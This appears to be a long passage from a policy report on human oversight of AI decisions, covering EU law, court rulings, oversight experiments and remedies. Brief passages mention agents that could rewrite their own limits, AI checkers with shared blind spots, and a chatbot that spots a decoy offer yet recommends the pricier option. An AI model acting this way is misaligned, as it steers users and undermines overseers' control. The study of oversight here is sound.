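Unlike Article 14, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives affected people a right that they can use themselves. Under its Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

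The word "solely" is the weak point, because a bank can argue that a human made the decision if a clerk glances at a score and clicks "refuse". The EU's Court of Justice considered a version of this problem in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

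The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because only the bank would have had a duty to give her one, and only SCHUFA would have been able to.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make what counts as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court looked at what determined the outcome, and under that test an official's power to overrule the score is not enough to take the decision outside Article 22. The law firm DLA Piper finds that the AI Act and data protection law are converging on the same practical expectations of overseers. Both could be right. An organisation whose staff weigh each case would probably satisfy both laws, but one that gives staff only the formal power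 to do so might not.

This makes the judgment one of the law's better answers to deference. Polish clerks rarely changed the computer's profile of an unemployed person, so under the court's reasoning the profile itself was arguably the decision. It is less clear how a court should rule if officials depart from a score in one case out of ten, or if an AI agent gives them a well-argued recommendation instead of a number.

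### The right to an explanation

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right covers most of the listed high-risk systems. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

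If an employer's software rejected Ana because of a gap in her employment, this right could help her find out. But Article 86 does not oblige the employer to reconsider. BEUC, a European consumer group, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Telling Ana that "our system assessed your overall suitability" would not do that.

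AlgoSoc expects the new right to have a limited effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar one and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not. The courts have strengthened the GDPR right. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company that ran the check had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

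It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so an employer could argue that there are no high-risk systems to explain before December 2027.

### Contestability and the Council of Europe convention

For a decision to be contestable, the person affected needs a formal right to a review, the reasons for the decision, and a reviewer who has the authority to change the result and must consider what the person submits. Robodebt's recipients found that the formal right alone was not enough.

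A person can also contest either the facts behind a decision or the values behind it. Ana might argue that the software misread her CV and that she never had a gap in her employment. Or she might accept that she had a gap because she was caring for a parent, and argue that it should not count against her. An official who can only correct mistakes could help with the first argument but not the second. If the second argument succeeded, the rule might change for everyone.

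The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an international convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 7 requires countries that join to take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. According to the official commentary, this means people should have control over the use and effects of AI in their lives, which goes well beyond Article 14 of the AI Act.

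The convention also covers collective autonomy. Countries must seek to protect their democratic processes, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. They must also give people affected by AI systems enough information to contest decisions, and an effective way to complain. However, these duties bind states, which have considerable freedom in how they fulfil them, particularly with regard to private companies. The convention therefore sets out what the law should protect more clearly than it provides a remedy for individuals, such as someone refused a loan.

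### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some legal scholars think people should have a right to have a human decide important matters about them. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, 2019) argues that in a democracy, those who judge others should also be subject to judgement. A judge could one day be a defendant, and a benefits officer could lose their job and claim benefits. A machine cannot be in either position, even if its decisions are more accurate. A human can also recognise that a case is unlike any that the people who wrote the rules had in mind.

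In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers several justifications for such a right, including accuracy, participation and reason-giving, and finds that none supports it in general. Huq thinks a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would usually protect people better. This is a serious challenge to requiring human decisions, since someone with a foreign surname might understandably prefer a carefully tested program to a caseworker who dislikes foreigners.

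For autonomy, it seems best to let the affected person choose, where possible, between accepting the machine's decision and asking a human to decide afresh. A rule that a human must always decide first would remove this choice and use up officials' time on cases that nobody disputes. But the choice has value only if the human reviewer has the time and independence to reach a different answer. Asking should also carry no penalty, such as a six-month wait for a benefit that the person needs to pay this month's rent.

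### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials can overrule an algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green finds two flaws in them.

One flaw is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. The evidence on approval requests and deference mostly supports Green on this point, but the call workers in Allegheny County show that people can sometimes catch errors.

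The policies also make bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency that could not defend a system on its merits can point out that an official makes the final decision. In 2016, for instance, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a secret commercial formula's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, partly because judges were free to disagree with it. If judges rarely know when to disagree, this freedom does little to protect the defendant, but it helps keep the formula in use. Vendors and agencies can also blame the official when something goes wrong.

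Green therefore proposes moving the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if they were approved. Under this proposal, Poland's government would have had to argue openly for sorting unemployed people into three profiles and show that clerks could recognise when a profile was wrong.

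Letting citizens approve or reject a system in advance would do more for collective autonomy than having clerks carefully check its decisions. But a majority might approve a system that treats an unpopular minority unfairly, especially if the minority's members cannot vote, as some of the parents in the Dutch benefits scandal could not. Advance approval also would not help a person whose file contained an unusual mistake two years later.

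Defenders of oversight can reply that even an imperfect overseer keeps someone responsible for the decision and preserves a way to appeal it. Suppose a caseworker catches only one wrong refusal in twenty. The caseworker still has to sign each refusal, the claimant can ask them for reasons, and a court knows how to review their decision. If the agency removed the caseworker for catching so few errors, claimants might have nobody to turn to.

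This reply has some merit, but it supports appeals much more than routine checking. The overseer who approves 300 refusals a day is poorly placed to reconsider any one of them. Someone who hears appeals sees fewer cases, hears from the claimant what may be wrong, and often gets evidence that the system never had. An agency can offer such appeals even if no human checked the original decision. Poland's job centres had routine checking but no such appeals. As for responsibility, a signature may only make the caseworker a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control, unless the people who chose the system also have to answer for it.

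### Recent international positions

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that it is no longer realistic for humans to approve every action an AI agent takes. They recommend that humans make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Overseers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. The report is a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

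Bengio and colleagues cite a Singaporean framework under which organisations should require approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and anything beyond the user's set limits. The user's limits matter most for personal autonomy because they can cover choices that the person wants to make even though they are neither dangerous nor irreversible. Relaxing approval for reliable agents is riskier for autonomy, because an agent could book a hundred trips without an error, and so be given more freedom, while ignoring its user's preference for trains. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that their principles do not rule out risks that spread through society to people uninvolved in an agent's operation.

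Britain wants governments to agree to a broader principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for this on 30 November 2026 in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law.

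The proposal does not specify which humans should keep control. A company whose executives could switch off all its agents would satisfy the principle in one sense, even if nobody outside the company could influence what the agents did. Disclosure and independent checks would probably do more for the public, which cannot challenge uses of AI that it does not know about.

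## What could make oversight protect autonomy better?

Disclosure and independent checks do little good if the people who use them are too busy to think or have no say over the result. To change this, some proposals would help overseers catch errors, others would help people make their own decisions, and a few would preserve the skills that people need for either. A proposal that helps with one aim can work against another. A chatbot that always gave the right answer would prevent errors, but its users would get no practice in finding answers themselves.

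### Thinking before the AI answers

Doctors sometimes take a "diagnostic time-out" to consider what else could explain a patient's symptoms. This is an example of cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such steps could stop people from relying too much on AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

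In the ordinary versions of the task, the system's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing versions, participants had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people who worked on the same meals without any AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing made up less than half of the difference. Across all the meals, including those where the AI system was right, forcing did not clearly change accuracy.

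The three forcing steps worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that recording one's own answer is better than waiting. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce that bias.

Making people explain their choices has had more success. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, had students write a short research proposal and then gave them eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately bad. One, for instance, cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones, while those who also had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41% and were no less likely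 to accept the good ones. The comparison covered 129 students, and many of their justifications were superficial even though they had only eight to write. Someone who had to justify fifty approvals a day would probably soon start reusing the same reason.

All these experiments measured whether people caught errors. Recording a view first could also help people keep a decision their own, because it gives them something to compare the AI's proposal with. If Ana had written down that she wanted work that felt worthwhile, she might have looked at a shortlist full of dental practices and asked what had happened to the charities. Mitchell and colleagues add that others can examine the record, so a manager could see how often people dropped their own view after hearing the agent's.

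But a recorded view may not last long. When the agent disagreed with them, analysts in the randomised trial often gave up a position they had already taken. People also cannot record a view they have not formed yet. The couple looking for a flat, for example, learned how much they valued light only by viewing flats.

An agent's plan seems a good place for cognitive forcing, since it usually contains more of the choices that depend on a person's values. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked some of their 214 participants to identify the assumptions behind an AI system's plan for a writing task. Others had to work out what would change if a key step were different, or do both. The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions worked best. However, people who answered these questions missed fewer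 errors only when compared with the "what if" group. They did not do significantly better than people who got no questions, and in one statistical analysis their feedback was less accurate. This is weak support for putting such questions into real products.

### Who wants friction?

Developers have little commercial reason to slow their users down. In Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment, participants found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones. Participants who liked and trusted the AI system most also tended to do worst when it was wrong. A company that chose the design its users preferred could therefore make them easier to mislead.

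But people can have good reasons to dislike friction. Someone who doesn't care about price-matching has no reason to write a paragraph defending a refund request, and a product that required this would leave them less time for things they do care about. Passi and Singh say the design problem is deciding when and where friction belongs.

For personal decisions, users could make that choice themselves. A user might ask an agent to slow them down before anything that affects their job, home or health, and to proceed without delay on everything else. They would be binding themselves in advance, like the smoker who tells a shopping agent to refuse orders for cigarettes, so the friction would be an exercise of their autonomy. This would not work for an official who handles other people's claims, because the official might turn off a step that mainly protects the claimants.

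### Hearing more than one option

The analysts had usually heard only one side of the argument, so an obvious remedy is an agent that makes the best case for each option. The nearest test comes from medicine, and the result was discouraging. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 American critical care doctors how much fluid and blood pressure medication they would give in difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

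Some doctors saw the AI system's top recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw treatments to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without any advice.

| What the doctor saw | Share of decisions that were optimal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% |
| One recommendation | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

Only the difference between one recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that one recommendation is better than several, but it also doesn't support the idea that offering several improves decisions. Some doctors found the options confusing, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

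The doctors who saw one recommendation did well even though the recommendations were poor. If they had always followed the system, only 31.8% of their decisions would have been optimal. When the advice was bad, they often chose a similar but better treatment. Seven doctors said the advice made them think harder about the patient, and five of these had seen a single recommendation. Experts can apparently make use of a specific proposal by looking for what is wrong with it.

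The analysts were new to farming, so they may have had less knowledge to argue from. The doctors also agreed on their goal, which was to keep the patient alive, but whether to count every farm equally depends partly on whose interests matter most, and no panel of experts can rate that choice as optimal. Someone who hears only one side of such a question has lost something even if they never make a mistake. A list of treatments also differs from an argument for each. A better test would be to repeat the analysts' trial with an agent that argued equally well for both options, then ask the analysts to explain why a colleague might have chosen differently.

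Researchers would also need to measure more than accuracy. Suppose two recruiters each make ten mistakes in a hundred applications, but one wrongly rejects ten people and the other wrongly accepts ten. They are equally accurate but follow different policies. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares ways of presenting AI advice by measuring separately how well people can tell cases apart and how readily they say yes. If advice changed only how readily a recruiter says yes, it would change the recruiter's policy, even if the number of errors stayed the same.

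### Chatbots that ask questions

An AI system could also ask questions that help people find their own answer instead of giving them one. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that began as a government unit, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI, and another could click to ask a chatbot for help. The other two groups had to send a chatbot at least one message before they answered each question. In one of these groups, the chatbot could recommend an answer. In the other, the chatbot was told to give no answers and to ask things like "What are we assuming is true here from the start?"

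Most of the questions tested well-known biases. In one, participants had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting and then learned that a library was offering a better room for free. They could not get their money back, so the amount they had paid should have made no difference. But without AI, people who had paid £300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid a £30 deposit. The chatbot that gave answers cut this gap to 16 points, while the chatbot that only asked questions had no clear effect.

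The pattern was similar for two of the other three biases. For one of them, people estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day after seeing a random number, either 100 or 50,000. Seeing the higher number raised the typical estimate by about 24,000 without AI, but by about 2,000 with the chatbot that gave answers. Reflection could hardly have helped as much here, because someone who doesn't know the birth rate won't discover it by examining their assumptions.

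The chatbot that gave answers made the fourth bias worse. People were choosing between magazine subscriptions, one of which was included only to make an expensive one look good. The chatbot could identify this trick and then recommend the expensive subscription anyway.

The chatbot that asked questions had a clear effect only on a moral problem. People had to say whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing a man off a bridge. Without AI, approval was about 71 points lower for pushing than for switching, and the questions narrowed this gap by about 14 points. BIT suggests that the questions made people notice what the two cases have in common. That may be good reflection, but many philosophers think pushing is worse because it uses the man as a means, so some people may also have given up a distinction they had good reason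 to draw.

Many participants also dropped out. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 70% of those whose chatbot gave answers and 65% of those whose chatbot asked questions. Most of the extra dropout was therefore probably due to having to use a chatbot at all, which added almost four minutes to a six-minute survey. Those who finished differed from those who left, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this could weaken or reverse several of the results.

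At the end, everyone worked on two new problems without AI. Neither chatbot had made people any better or worse at avoiding the biases. A few minutes is too short to teach or destroy a skill, but the result gives no reason to think that being asked good questions helps people make better decisions after they stop using the chatbot.

### Koralus's philosophical agents

Koralus makes a more ambitious proposal for an AI agent that works like a good philosophy tutor. Such a tutor makes sure a student has considered the main questions about a subject, but does not try to persuade the student of the tutor's own view, which the student may never learn.

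Koralus argues that people's changes of mind are still their own when an outside question prompts them. Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. They are then asked whether they would know the time if they looked at a broken watch at noon and it happened to show noon. Like most people, they say they would not, even though their belief would be true and justified, and so they change their mind about what knowledge is. It makes no difference whether the question came from a book, a friend or a machine, because they answered it using their own judgment.

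The agent would draw on what Koralus calls inquiry complexes, which are sets of questions that a truth-seeking community thinks a sound judgement on a subject should withstand. For someone choosing a medical treatment, the questions might come from both doctors and former patients. The agent would ask only some of them, because Koralus also wants it to keep the person's mental effort low. Ana's agent might have asked only whether she would accept a lower salary for work she believed in, and that question could have kept the charities among her options.

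This goes further towards keeping a decision one's own than any of the other remedies, but whoever chooses the questions can steer the answers. An agent could ask Ana ten thoughtful questions about career progression and none about charities. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look a lot like a philosopher, so he also demands that users own their agents and decide which communities' questions they use, that nobody can change an agent without permission, and that the agent protects privacy well enough for people to think freely. He would also like users to have many competing agents and sets of questions to choose from.

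If all this worked, the user would still set the aims. But few companies now sell anything like it, and most people may not want to run their own agent. BIT's trial is a weak test of the idea because its chatbot asked general questions that no community had developed for the subject. It does suggest that people sometimes need an answer more than a question. An agent would have to recognise when someone is unsure what they want and when they just don't know a fact.

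### What organisations can change

A well-designed screen will not help an overseer who has 300 cases to get through by five o'clock. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also list changes that employers can make, along with changes to the agents themselves:

| Remedy | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer approvals, each covering a complete piece of work | Catching errors | Some harm may be done before anyone looks |
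| Approvals that offer alternatives | Keeping the decision one's own | More reading and possible confusion |
| Planted errors | Finding out how many errors overseers miss | Time spent on fake problems |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Attention, and so catching errors | More staff, who know each case less well |
| Regular work without AI | Skill | Slower and sometimes worse work |
| Overseers who gain nothing from approval | Willingness to refuse | Separate staff for doing and checking the work |

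Mitchell and colleagues base these remedies largely on research into older kinds of automation and AI advice, so it is uncertain how well they would work with agents. They recommend combining several remedies. Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not depending on tired people to notice that they are tired.

Fewer approvals should reduce approval fatigue, but someone has to decide which requests are important enough to keep. A rule based on danger would require approval before an agent deletes a database, but not before it discards every charity. To protect autonomy, the rule would also have to require approval for safe choices that the user might care about.

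Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test the staff. An employer could similarly test an overseer by planting errors in an AI agent's work, but would need to plant a lot of them. If an overseer catches five out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. If they catch fifty out of a hundred, it is probably between 40% and 60%. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones, and it is much easier to plant a wrong number than a reasonable choice that the overseer would not have made.

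The most direct way to preserve skill is to work regularly without AI. Call workers in Allegheny County got this practice from reports that came without a score. An employer could deliberately withhold the AI's output in some cases, but if the AI system is better than the staff, someone will get a worse decision so that staff can practise. It would be fairer to practise on old or invented cases, as pilots practise emergencies in a simulator.

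Passi and Singh put more weight on giving overseers power than on keeping them alert. They want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, cancel its access, order a rerun or challenge its output before anyone relies on it. These people need training, knowledge of the field and time that their employer counts as part of the job. Developers should let users click on any part of a result to see the steps that produced it. A biologist could then have clicked on the fruit flies' average speed and discovered that it came from one fly.

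Passi and Singh also want organisations to secure access to an agent's records, and the right to an independent review, before adopting the agent. Otherwise they would depend on the supplier's goodwill if something went wrong. The reviews would cover security breaches and cases where an agent departed from the proper method. This is one of the few proposals under which the fruit fly result would count as a failure even though the number was right.

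These remedies mostly help the overseer and the organisation. A claimant may benefit if the person checking their case is well rested and free to refuse, but the claimant gets no more say in the decision unless they also have a right to challenge it.

### Overseeing the overseers

To find out whether oversight works, an employer could track how quickly people approve, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes are higher. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance. They also warn that people may change their behavior to look better on these measures. For example, overseers might leave a file open for longer without reviewing it, or reject a few sound recommendations to avoid appearing to agree too often.

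An overseer whose every pause is recorded may have less control over their own work than before, even though the aim was to protect human judgement. Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* that researchers at a workshop on AI in schools thought oversight could support agency but also restrict it through excessive monitoring and rigid rules. A teacher who has to check and sign every comment an AI system makes on homework may have less freedom to decide how to teach.

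Viberg and colleagues point out that automation without human oversight can sometimes increase people's agency. If the teacher let the system comment on spelling unchecked, they could spend the time saved helping students understand comments on their arguments. A few wrong corrections would get through, but the teacher would do more of the work that needs their judgement.

Employers could reduce the harm from monitoring by showing each overseer's results only to that overseer and using team-wide figures to decide when to reduce caseloads. Overseers could also help set the rules. This would be harder to arrange if the employer wanted someone to blame.

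### Using AI to supervise AI

Since people cannot read everything agents do, many developers now have AI systems check it. An automated checker does not become less thorough after fifty requests, and it can examine every action where a person could examine only a sample. Mitchell and colleagues support automated checks of things that require no judgement. They also mention "guardian agents", which could alert users to signs that their oversight is getting worse. *AI Watchdog* proposes an agent that warns people when another AI system is manipulating them in conversation.

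Such checks could catch many errors, but two checkers are much better than one only if they miss different things. If each misses 20% of harmful actions, 4% will get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% will when they miss the same actions. Models trained on the same data may well share blind spots, which people would struggle to discover if they had stopped looking themselves.

The supervising system also needs a standard to apply, and in most products the developer writes that standard and so sets the aims. A checker that tests only whether an action is safe will approve a job search that leaves out every charity. But Ana could use a second agent, from another company, to read the discarded adverts and show her any she might have wanted. That would help her keep the decision her own, provided she had told the second agent enough about what she wanted. She would still be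 relying on an AI system to find what she was missing, so it would make sense to look at a few of the discarded adverts herself.

### Reserving decisions for people

Some decisions could stay entirely with people. Without an AI recommendation, they would have nothing to defer to and would keep practising their own judgment. A country could require judges to decide prison sentences without AI, for example, and a school could do the same for expulsions. The rule would have to cover informal advice too, since a judge who asked a chatbot for its opinion could defer to it much as they could to an official recommendation.

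Sivaraman and colleagues also compared their AI system's recommendations with what doctors had actually done for 6,928 patients who probably had sepsis. They estimated that following the system would have led to better outcomes overall. Sepsis plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide, so if the estimate is right, a rule that kept AI out of these decisions could lead to many avoidable deaths. But the estimate comes from past records, and the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complicated cases. In the experiment with difficult cases, no form of advice made doctors perform significantly better than they did alone.

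This suggests reserving questions about aims for people more often than questions about means. A patient should be able to decide whether a few more months of life are worth a harsh treatment, while an AI system might help the doctor work out the dose. Aims and means can be hard to separate in practice, as the choice of how to weight the farms showed. But a hospital could at least require someone to ask the patient what they want before the system recommends anything.

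It also matters who a decision is reserved for. A rule that a human must decide who gets a council flat may give the power to an official and leave the applicant with no more say than before. A law that stopped people from using an AI agent to choose their own career would take away an option that some had good reasons to want. Reserving decisions for humans therefore makes most sense where public power is used, because citizens can choose through their representatives which decisions people should make and answer for. In their private lives, people can reserve decisions for themselves.

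### The case against fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that nobody should build AI systems that can write and run new code without limits set by people. Those systems are at the top of their scale. Systems at the bottom produce output that has no effect on what a program does next, and systems higher up choose which tools to use and when to take another step.

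One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their planes before people compared the different warning systems and realised that there was no attack. A system that could respond by itself might have started a war. The example is a good argument for keeping people between a warning and a nuclear launch, where a mistake would be irreversible and there are few decisions to review, but it is less relevant to an agent that reorganises someone's photographs.

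Their proposal would protect people's ability to stop a system and change what it is for, which the other remedies assume. Approvals and planted errors would be of little use if an agent could rewrite its own limits. But it is hard to define which systems are fully autonomous. Coding agents already write and run programs all day, and whether they qualify depends on how firmly other software and people restrict them. A company might also keep its system from qualifying by employing a person whose only job was to press "continue".

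There would also be drawbacks. A person who can concentrate for only an hour a day may gain most from an agent that needs very little supervision. Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli recognise agents' benefits and object only to full autonomy, so such a person could still have a capable agent that works within fixed limits.

A ban would not address many of the threats to human autonomy. The Polish profiling system only added up scores and could not act by itself, yet it determined what help unemployed people could apply for. Limits on system autonomy can preserve people's power to change course, but they do not determine who has that power or whether everyone else can influence those who have it.
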